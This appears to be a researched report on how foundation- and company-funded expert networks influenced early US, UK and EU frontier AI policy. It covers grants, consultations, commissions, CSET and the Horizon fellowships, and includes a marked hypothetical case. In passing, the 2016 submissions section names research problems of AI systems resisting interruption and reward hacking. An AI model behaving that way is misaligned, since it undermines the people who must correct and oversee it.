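# How Funded Expert Networks Shaped Early Frontier AI Policy

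## What funded expert networks are and how their influence can be traced

A funded expert network is a set of researchers, advisers and advocates who work in several organisations but share funders, staff and policy ideas. Between about 2014 and 2024, such networks supplied much of the expertise that governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union used to make their first frontier AI policies. Frontier AI, a term governments began using in 2023, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Foundations, AI companies and advocacy groups paid for the networks' work. The practical question is who paid the experts who advised governments on which AI risks to worry about, and whether that funding made a difference.

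The experts disagreed about which harms to put first. Some gave priority to catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, loss of human control or extinction. Others worked on present harms, which researchers have already documented from AI in use, including discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became a large backer of work on catastrophic risk. The foundation is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time and many of whose members put catastrophic risk first. Other foundations supported research on present harms, and AI companies employed their own policy staff. The same test of influence has to apply to all of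 these groups, or the results will only reflect the tester's bias against particular donors.

Much of what the networks gave officials was an information subsidy, meaning free research, drafting or staff time for officials who lack their own. A legislator's office with no machine-learning engineer can learn a good deal from a free briefing, but the same briefing may also serve the interests of the donor who funded it. Critics therefore speak of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves a regulated industry or other special interest rather than the public.

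### How a problem reaches the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which officials come to work seriously on a problem. It is separate from the choice of a remedy. A government may take up the danger of AI-assisted weapons and then require licences, require reporting or do nothing.

The standard account of policy change comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, on US federal health and transport policy. Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice move more or less independently, and adapted it into three streams. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes a problem stream in which attention shifts abruptly between issues and only a tiny fraction of problems ever receive it. Major events and public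 feedback on existing programmes can both draw attention to an issue, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes. In the policy stream, specialists work slowly on solutions, often before anyone in office has asked for them. The politics stream covers policymakers' motive and opportunity to act, including the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and changes of government. Policy changes markedly only when the three streams come together during a brief "window of opportunity".

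Expert networks work mostly in the policy stream. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, a page of extracts from the book, includes Kingdon's description of how they work there. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and analysts try out ideas on one another over lunch and in papers, testimony and draft bills, for years if necessary. Most ideas fade, and those that last have usually gone through a long "softening up" in which others amend them and get used to them. A compute threshold, a legal trigger based on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, is the sort of proposal that needs this preparation, because a legislator is unlikely to think of it unaided in the week after a crisis.

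Kingdon calls people who push a solution and wait for its moment policy entrepreneurs. They are well connected and persistent, but Kingdon compares them to surfers waiting for a wave they cannot create. This suggests that money could make a difference during the wait. A foundation can seldom cause a crisis or decide an election, but it can pay specialists to keep a proposal ready through the years when nobody in office wants it.

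Kingdon was sceptical about searching for the origin of ideas. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he argued that such a search never ends because every idea has an earlier source. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *John W. Kingdon*, he holds that an item's prominence depends less on where it came from than on how receptive the government is. If he is right, a donor's name in a think tank's accounts explains little unless one also knows why officials were ready to listen.

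The framework's weakness here is that it fits almost any law, because someone looking back can find a problem, a solution and a political moment. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and repeat the complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. Cairney and Jones found that even many of the better applications used the framework superficially. The three streams help identify when and where a network could have acted, but they cannot show that it did.

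### When experts persuade

Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, offered a more specific theory of expert influence. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The community's members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

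In Haas's account, officials who are uncertain about an unfamiliar technical problem need specialists to interpret it, because they cannot work out their own interests from raw data. If some of those specialists then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, the institutions can adopt their view of the problem and keep it long after the first round of advice. Haas expected the effect to be greatest where officials regulate something for the first time and hold no strong views about it, which was close to the situation with frontier AI in 2023.

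*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) describes a classic case of expert success. When a community of services experts began its work, governments did not treat services such as banking as part of trade. The experts persuaded them to include services in the world trade talks, despite a settled preference for protection. Once governments had adopted the idea, the experts' influence waned.

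Haas's definition of an epistemic community doesn't mention funding, which makes the concept hard to apply to AI. Cross argues that the community's policy goals must follow from its members' knowledge, and that it loses its authority if they come from somewhere else. Companies act from self-interest and lobbying groups from a fixed agenda, so neither qualifies. A think tank funded by foundation grants may or may not qualify, depending on whether its staff drew their conclusions from the evidence or already held them, which outsiders can rarely tell. Some critics whom Cross cites doubt that experts can be separated from interest groups in this way: Ronald Krebs suspects that experts may just pursue their own careers and interests, while James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop think they end up bargaining in coalitions like everyone else. "Funded expert network" is a safer term because it implies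 nothing about motives.

Cross also condensed earlier research on when such communities persuade, and Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, drew five conditions from that summary:

- The issue is both uncertain and politically salient.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they and other actors want.
- The field has "policy field coherence": respected numbers exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of the institutions they address.
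- The experts act early, while the terms of debate are open, or at a technocratic stage of the work.
- They are credible, and their coalition is more cohesive and surer of its aims than its competitors.

Belfield judged that all five favoured the "AI community" of 2013 to 2019, and expected the window for influence to narrow, but not close, as the terms of debate hardened. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and so was assessing the community from inside it. The judgement also rests on a small change of wording. Cross's summary has experts doing better on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones, while Belfield writes "technical systems", a category that AI fits far more easily. Belfield also defined the community very broadly, including both OpenAI and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. When people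 concerned with catastrophic risk and people concerned with present harms compete for the same minister's attention, they become rival coalitions, and the finding of cohesion no longer holds.

### The records and their gaps

Favourable conditions make influence likely, but an investigator needs records to show that it happened. Nobody designed the available records for this purpose.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
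|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Recipient, amount, date, a line or two on purpose | Donors publish by choice and may omit grants or post them late; a grant for general support cannot be matched to any one paper or meeting |
| US tax filings | Yearly accounts of charities, including the grants they make | They appear a year or more late; most charities may withhold their donors' names, and money can pass through intermediary funds |
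| Lobbying registers | In the US, clients, spending, bills and the bodies contacted; in the EU, budgets and some meetings | US reports do not name the officials contacted, and testimony does not count as lobbying; Britain's statutory register covers consultants but not in-house lobbyists |
| Fellowship rosters | Names, and often host offices and dates | What a fellow worked on, and whether anyone used it |
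| Witness lists | Who testified and when, usually with a written statement | Who suggested the witness, and any private briefing; US House disclosure rules cover government money but not foundation grants |
| Consultation dockets | Dated submissions from named groups | Phone calls, meetings and drafts that never entered the docket |
| Documents obtained under freedom-of-information law | Emails, diaries and drafts, the closest view of who wrote what | The US act does not reach Congress; American, British and EU rules all let officials withhold some internal deliberation |

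Consultation dockets seem to be the most complete of these sources, but they take a lot of work to use. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal dockets on AI, filing freedom-of-information requests for 146 that agencies had not published. They then dropped 10,452 comments with very short attachments, four-fifths of them from individuals, along with appended reports and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments, largely from organisations. Among these, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for the same length of text, which led Tran and colleagues to doubt that comments alone give industry control over what regulators know. Companies that can speak to an agency directly also have less need to submit comments.

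### Five steps from money to law

A claim that a funded network shaped a policy contains several smaller claims, each of which needs its own proof:

1. A donor gave money.
2. The recipient gained access to officials.
3. The recipient delivered advice.
4. The advice appears in an official text.
5. The text would have been different without the advice.

Evidence for one item on this list does not prove the next, though public arguments often treat it as if it did. Grants do not prove access, because many grantees never meet an official and many experts without grants do. Access does not prove advice either, since a diary entry that reads "AI discussion" does not show what anyone said, and a fellow in a legislator's office may spend the year on unrelated bills.

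Officials often cite advice without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court. A think tank's name in a footnote is therefore weak evidence that officials adopted its proposal. Distinctive wording is better evidence, because an unusual phrase shared by a consultation response and a later statute was probably copied. Phrases lose this value as they spread, and "general-purpose AI model", the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, is now too common to be good evidence of influence.

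The last step is the hardest. Tran and colleagues also cite Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies regulation, for the point that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. The group may have wanted what officials were going to do anyway.

The list can also understate influence. An expert who convinces a minister that a danger is real may leave no wording in the final text, because government lawyers write it. A comparison of documents is especially likely to miss influence over which problems a government addresses, as opposed to how it addresses them.

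### An invented case

Suppose that a foundation gives $3 million to the Harrow Institute, an imaginary think tank, in 2021. In May 2023 the institute's director tells a legislative committee that developers should notify a regulator before they train any model above a compute threshold. In December the legislature passes a law with a notification clause that repeats a dozen of the director's words. The grant database, the witness list, the transcript and the statute between them establish everything on the list except the last item. A newspaper then reports that the foundation wrote the law. (Critics made a claim of this general kind about RAND, an American research organisation, and the US executive order on AI of 2023.)

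Suppose next that the director had published the same proposal in 2018. The donor then chose someone who already agreed with it rather than buying an opinion. The grant may still have mattered, because without it the institute might have had two employees and no invitation to testify. A critic of the donor therefore has to answer both whether the law would differ without the advice and whether the advice would have reached the committee without the money.

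Emails might show that the committee's lawyer settled on a notification rule in April and then asked the institute for suitable language. That would be a clear case of an information subsidy, because the institute supplied wording for a decision that others had made. The institute could still have influenced the policy, because whoever drafts the wording may also choose the threshold that determines which companies have to comply.

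Or the consultation docket might show that five other groups made the same proposal before May. In that case, the clause would probably have been included without the Harrow Institute. But if four of the five depend on grants from the same foundation, the apparent broad agreement partly reflects one donor's funding, and the foundation had more influence than it first seemed, even though the institute had less. Researchers who count submissions without checking who paid for them will miss this.

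The newspaper's story would be credible if a series of dated drafts showed that the clause was missing before the hearing and present after it, and that the committee had favoured a rival clause and then dropped it. Haas recommends much the same procedure for epistemic communities: identify the members and their beliefs, trace what they did, find the credible alternatives that their influence closed off, and test other explanations. Haas also recommends comparing countries with and without an active community, and the years before and after it arrived. The case would be stronger if a neighbouring legislature faced the same events without a Harrow Institute and passed a law with no notification rule.

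Such comparisons are scarce for AI because few governments wrote rules for frontier models in these years, those governments watched one another closely, and the same experts often advised more than one of them. Interviews can provide some of the missing evidence, but the people best placed to know also have reasons to slant their answers. Grantees want to show their donors results, opponents want someone to blame, and officials like to think they reached their own conclusions.

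## First grants, research centres and commissions, 2014–2022

### Early money for catastrophic risk

The first academic centres to study catastrophic risk from AI were at Oxford and Cambridge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from the computing author James Martin. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with initial funding from Tallinn. Both centres also studied other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

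Larger sums followed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that would outperform people at almost everything. That year Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit near Boston, and in January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects, most of them technical work at universities. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Open Philanthropy entered the field by putting about $1.2 million into the same round.

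Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 and gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In March 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had wealthy backers, and Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. The grant gave the foundation a say at OpenAI but did not oblige any government official to listen to it.

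Most of this money paid for technical research, on the theory that the danger from AI would come from builders specifying its goals badly. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) objected that researchers were treating a political problem as a technical one and not questioning the economic system in which companies build AI. The technical framing made the grantees easy for governments to deal with, because a request for research funds is much easier for an official to meet than a request for a new law.

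### What the White House heard in 2016

Company leaders weren't asking for new law either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the BBC in 2016 that it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson (2016) quoted that remark in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* and replied that governments already had an AI policy, made up of research budgets, driverless-car rules, patent law and much else, but had never considered it as a whole. They wanted governments to take up questions including liability, autonomous weapons, biased decisions and lost jobs. Their list did not include loss of human control, although Miles Brundage later worked at Bostrom's institute and then at OpenAI. The split between catastrophic risk and present harms had barely formed in 2016.

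The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, held five public workshops on AI between May and July 2016 and asked for written comments. It received 161, but that number makes the consultation look more substantial than it was. The first 17 entries in its *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) include three from the same person, one exact duplicate, a truck driver's plea against automation and a one-line instruction to use "Clarke's three laws", presumably a slip for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

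Organisations wrote too. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from 14 responses that bear on safety or the long term. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, and it wrote two of the 14 itself, so the selection probably makes the subject look more prominent than it was in the whole docket. It is still a good guide to who held which view:

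- Bostrom's institute named four research topics that it considered ready for funding. They were how to supervise a system when feedback is scarce, how to keep a system from resisting interruption, how to stop it from satisfying the letter of its goal in a destructive way, and how to infer what its users want.
- The Future of Life Institute asked for more money for research of this kind. So did Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, about eight months before Open Philanthropy's grant, which therefore cannot have bought that opinion.
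- Google and its research arm X endorsed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.
- The US Chamber of Commerce put fears of rogue AI down to a misunderstanding of the technology, and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, consigned "doomsday scenarios" to science fiction.
- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, wrote that most of the field doubted the prospect of superintelligence. It also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and asked whether some automated decisions should be slowed down so that people could oversee them.

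Nate Soares, director of MIRI, the organisation most worried about extinction, agreed with the companies in advising against broad regulation. He recommended technical research and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Science and Technology Council report by officials from across the federal government, considered it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. It concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified: fix existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

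Work by the funded centres nevertheless appears in the document. The officials cited a survey of AI researchers that Bostrom had co-written, a review of past AI forecasts that MIRI counts among its papers, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. They recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior leaders. They also reprinted the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. Two of the five, reward hacking and scalable oversight, were also on the list from Bostrom's institute. That overlap can't be credited to any one donor, because Google staff had helped write the paper and Google had promoted it.

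The National Science and Technology Council discussed discrimination more fully. It described fairness as a common theme of three of the five workshops, and discussed the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of racially skewed risk scores in criminal courts and a study of predictive policing by Upturn, a non-profit research group. Officials had been working on present harms for at least two years before they asked anyone about superintelligence. The council noted that the White House had raised the same concerns about discrimination in reports on "big data" in 2014 and earlier in 2016.

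President Obama's remarks support this. In a *Wired* interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, he said that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about a "singularity". MIRI reproduced another part of the interview, in which Obama mentioned having spoken with people like Musk and saw some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence. Musk therefore had access to the president, and the resulting advice was to keep watch. MIRI was satisfied with this and called the report's recommendations reasonable.

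### What the House of Commons heard

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own report. The committee's report says that members took up the subject because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They did not need a think tank to persuade them, but celebrity warnings did affect the tone of the proceedings. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first hearing with Musk's line about "summoning the demon".

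The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. At least four submissions came from the network concerned with catastrophic risk. The Oxford and Cambridge centres, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy group with roots in effective altruism, sent one jointly. The Global Priorities Project also sent its own, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute and Price each sent one individually. Other submissions came from DeepMind, Microsoft, Deloitte, BAE Systems, the trade association techUK, universities, professional bodies and a panel of 61 primary-school children. Evidence on bias came from researchers at Nottingham and from newspaper articles, including one by Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who soon afterwards co-founded a research institute on the social effects of AI.

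Cotton-Barratt, one of the 12 witnesses, told members that surveyed experts, on average, saw about a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI during the 2020s and even odds by a date between 2040 and 2050. Asked what legislators should do, Cotton-Barratt advised them to leave the long-term questions open for now and write near-term rules that would still work after radical improvements in the technology. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against certain weapons, wanted new international law on autonomous weapons.

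The committee concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide rules. It listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues that needed attention. It noted the debate over general AI and quoted Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warning against complacency, but made no recommendation specific to the danger from general AI.

Cotton-Barratt told the hearing that Britain was "world-leading" in research on the implications of AI and had "the intellectual leadership". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee attributed this view to Cotton-Barratt in the body of its report, then adopted it as its own conclusion, using both phrases. This is good evidence that advice entered an official text, although the advice was a researcher's praise for their own field.

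The main recommendation, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, is harder to attribute. The joint submission had called for a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into fertility treatment. But the campaign group Future Advocacy made the same point, the innovation foundation Nesta had published a plan for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" that February, and Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, had praised Warnock's inquiry at the first hearing. The committee could therefore have reached the idea without the Oxford and Cambridge centres. The government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and the commission was never set up. Later that year, ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with a remit closer to privacy and bias.

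### Eric Schmidt and national security

The network around Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had more direct access to lawmakers. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, and Schmidt became its chair while still a director of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 15 commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Taxpayers rather than donors funded the commission, which at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 that freedom-of-information law applied to the commission and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

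The commissioners delivered a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021. They warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI, and proposed large increases in research spending, a lead of two generations in advanced chips, and tighter export controls on the equipment for making them. They gave little attention to loss of human control, though they wanted the president to reaffirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They also supplied draft legislation, which was an information subsidy, though Congress had ordered and paid for it. Congress put a number of their proposals into its annual defence acts, starting before the final report appeared. When the commission closed that autumn, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by the commission's former executive director.

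Schmidt also had connections inside the White House. In March 2022 Alex Thompson of Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had paid the salaries of two OSTP employees through a fund at the Federation of American Scientists. One of them became the office's chief of staff. More than a dozen people in the office of about 140 had some association with Schmidt, and OSTP's lawyers had raised concerns because he held investments in fields the office dealt with. Schmidt Futures defended the payments as help for an underfunded office.

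These posts prove that Schmidt funded people at OSTP and had access to the office, but there is no sign that they changed any document on AI. OSTP's most prominent AI document of that year, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was about discrimination and privacy, which were not Schmidt's main themes.

### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Money from the donors most concerned with catastrophic risk reached the national-security world through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Jason Matheny, who founded it in January 2019, had worked at Bostrom's institute and later directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He also sat on Schmidt's commission. Helen Toner moved from Open Philanthropy to become CSET's director of strategy.

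CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper gives no breakdown, but the foundation's grant announcements support a figure of about that size. The two largest awards were $55 million in January 2019 and about $39 million in August 2021, a total of about $94 million, and the exact sum depends on which smaller awards are included. "Received" is misleading because Open Philanthropy meant the first grant to last five years and the second three, so much of the money was for work after 2021. Spread over the whole period, the two grants come to roughly $17 million a year, which is still a very large budget for a new think tank with one dominant donor.

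The research CSET produced for officials with this money had little to do with extinction. Its analysts translated Chinese policy documents, counted AI graduates and their visas, and mapped the supply chain for advanced chips. Some of them argued for controls on chip-making equipment, as Schmidt's commission did. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and equipment to China in October 2022, the decision matched the advice of both bodies. Matheny had belonged to both, and by then he had also served in the White House, which had taken staff on loan from CSET. Given these ties, the match is evidence that the advice reached policy, but it doesn't show how much CSET added to what the commission, the Commerce Department and the China specialists already in government would have done anyway.

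The Washington Examiner concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views. It also points out that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The investment gave him a commercial interest in AI policy, but it came two years after the founding grant to CSET, so it cannot explain why the foundation set CSET up.

### Present harms and the AI Bill of Rights

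AI Now, a research institute at New York University, grew out of the last of the 2016 White House workshops, which OSTP and the National Economic Council hosted with the university. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, led the workshop and turned it into a permanent institute in 2017. Its early supporters included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Microsoft, so this network also had company money at the start.

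Other foundations soon joined in. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Ford Foundation supported the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. In 2021 Ford, MacArthur and other donors gave $3.7 million to start a research institute under Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. Even the $27 million fund, which many projects shared, was only about half the size of CSET's first grant.

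The researchers could measure the harm, an advantage that money could not supply. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Error rates were as high as 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, Buolamwini testified about facial recognition to a House committee, and members of both parties expressed alarm.

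People from the network then entered government. Rashida Richardson, formerly AI Now's director of policy research, joined OSTP in 2021. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had served on the board of Data & Society, another New York institute, led the work on the Blueprint. Whittaker and two AI Now colleagues went to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. White House posts should count as evidence of access for AI Now's associates if they do for Schmidt's.

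The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, on 4 October 2022. It sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of a human alternative. The principles closely follow the literature on AI's present harms. The examples come largely from hiring, housing, policing and health care, and the document does not discuss superintelligence. An appendix lists the companies, civil-rights groups and researchers OSTP consulted.

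### The agendas in late 2022

By then, work on catastrophic risk had briefly gained a second very rich donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with talk of donating up to $1 billion within the year. By September it had committed around $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and many grantees lost promised money or faced demands to return what they had received. The fund lasted under nine months, too short for most of its policy grants to produce anything an official could use.

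FTX collapsed about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Governments were then mostly working on other AI problems. US policymakers were focused on competition with China, discrimination and consumer protection, and the standards agency, NIST, was finishing a voluntary risk-management framework. One exception was a bill that Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced in June, which ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies. It passed in December as part of the annual defence act. In Brussels, legislators were negotiating the AI Act, which sorted AI systems mainly by their use. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021 after taking advice from an expert group set up in 2018.

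Britain had made the strongest written commitment. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals diverge from people's, and promised to work with researchers on catastrophic risks. But in July 2022 ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators and have them focus on identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones. Because this plan made no provision for the long-term risk, the 2021 statement is weak evidence that the problem was on the government's agenda.

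| Network | Money | Access | Advice | Trace in official text | Text would have differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk centres | Tallinn, Musk, Open Philanthropy | White House workshop, Commons hearing | Submissions in both countries, 2016 | Citations and some wording, little policy | Not shown |
| Schmidt and national security | Public funds for the commission; Schmidt's own for posts and the successor body | Commission seats, White House posts | Final report with draft laws | Yes, in defence acts | Not shown, but the best case |
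| CSET | Open Philanthropy | Matheny's commission seat and White House service | Research on chips, talent and China | Export controls match its advice | Not shown |
| Present-harms groups | MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar, some companies | Workshop, hearings, White House and trade commission posts | Research and testimony | Yes, in the Blueprint | Not shown |

Schmidt's commission has the best claim to have changed a policy text, because Congress enacted some of the legislative language it wrote. But Congress had created the commission to receive such proposals, and both parties already wanted to outpace China. The present-harms groups' influence is also hard to establish, since the White House was writing about biased algorithms in 2014, before AI Now existed. The catastrophic-risk centres had money, hearings and citations by 2016, but by 2022 neither the American nor the British government had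 made their central concern a main focus of its AI policy.

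## Fellowships that place experts in government

The two White House employees whose salaries came from Schmidt's philanthropy were among hundreds of people who work in Congress and federal agencies while an outside organisation pays them. By 2023, several programmes were placing AI specialists this way. Outside organisations usually either sponsor a fellow in a congressional office or lend an employee to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA).

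### Working for government on an outside payroll

The sponsor of a congressional fellowship, usually a non-profit, raises the money, selects the fellows and trains them for a few weeks. The fellows then interview with members' offices and committees. A fellow stays with an office for about a year, and the office pays nothing from its budget. The fellow works under the office's senior staff and may do much of the same work, including research, preparing hearings and drafting bills.

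When an outside sponsor pays someone to work in the Senate for more than four weeks, that person's supervisor must file a report naming the sponsor and the amount. The report does not have to name the sponsor's donors. Under House guidance, members should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, except through what the fellows learn.

A loan under the IPA works differently:

1. An agency finds a specialist at a state or local government, a university or an eligible non-profit. Since 1997 agencies have decided for themselves which non-profits qualify, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).
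2. The agency, the employer and the specialist agree on duties, supervision, length and pay. The loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.
3. The specialist almost always goes "on detail", which means that they remain an employee of the home institution and it keeps paying them.
4. The agency reimburses the home institution for all, some or none of the cost.

The *IPA Toolkit*, a guide from the government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, says the office has used all three kinds of payment. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service policy is that whichever side benefits most should pay more of the cost. An IPA loan therefore does not prove that a donor paid for anyone's government work. Finding out who paid requires looking at the individual agreement.

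Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, people on detail are subject to much of federal ethics law, including the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, the financial disclosure rules and the limits on lobbying former colleagues. The conflict statute bars them from matters that affect their own finances or those of their home employer, but it does not extend to the employer's donors. For example, a professor on loan from Georgetown could not handle a grant to the university but could work on a rule affecting a company in which a Georgetown donor held shares.

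The IPA covers staff loans to a "Federal agency", which includes the executive branch and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not senators' offices or congressional committees. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the October 2023 report that made these placements controversial, wrongly cited the Act as the legal basis for fellows on Capitol Hill. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the mistake in *Fortune*. The error matters because the conflict-of-interest statute that binds people detailed to an agency does not cover congressional fellows.

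### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Politico focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that began as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. Zwetsloot recalled in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that engineers without policy experience were risky to hire and that few programmes offered it. Open Philanthropy agreed to support a trial.

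In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited fellowship applications from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. It committed $2,869,940 to the first class of fellows in January 2022. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress, where one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other joined a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Five of the 15 specialised in biosecurity rather than AI.

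The fellows came from a mixture of backgrounds, according to their biographies, which Open Philanthropy also published. Three had worked at centres that work on catastrophic risk, including those at Oxford and Cambridge. Three others had worked on algorithmic bias or AI ethics, and one of these spent the fellowship on a project about equity in government technology.

Horizon became a separate organisation later in 2022. Its applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The 2023 fellows got about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how government works and how to write for policymakers. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and Horizon provides introductions and interview coaching. The hosts decide whom to take and what work to give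 them. Horizon funds fellows for a year or two. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates.

The programme grew quickly. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a charity that advises donors, counted more than 50 placements. In an early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon reported more than 80 since 2022. Only a small share of these placements were in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

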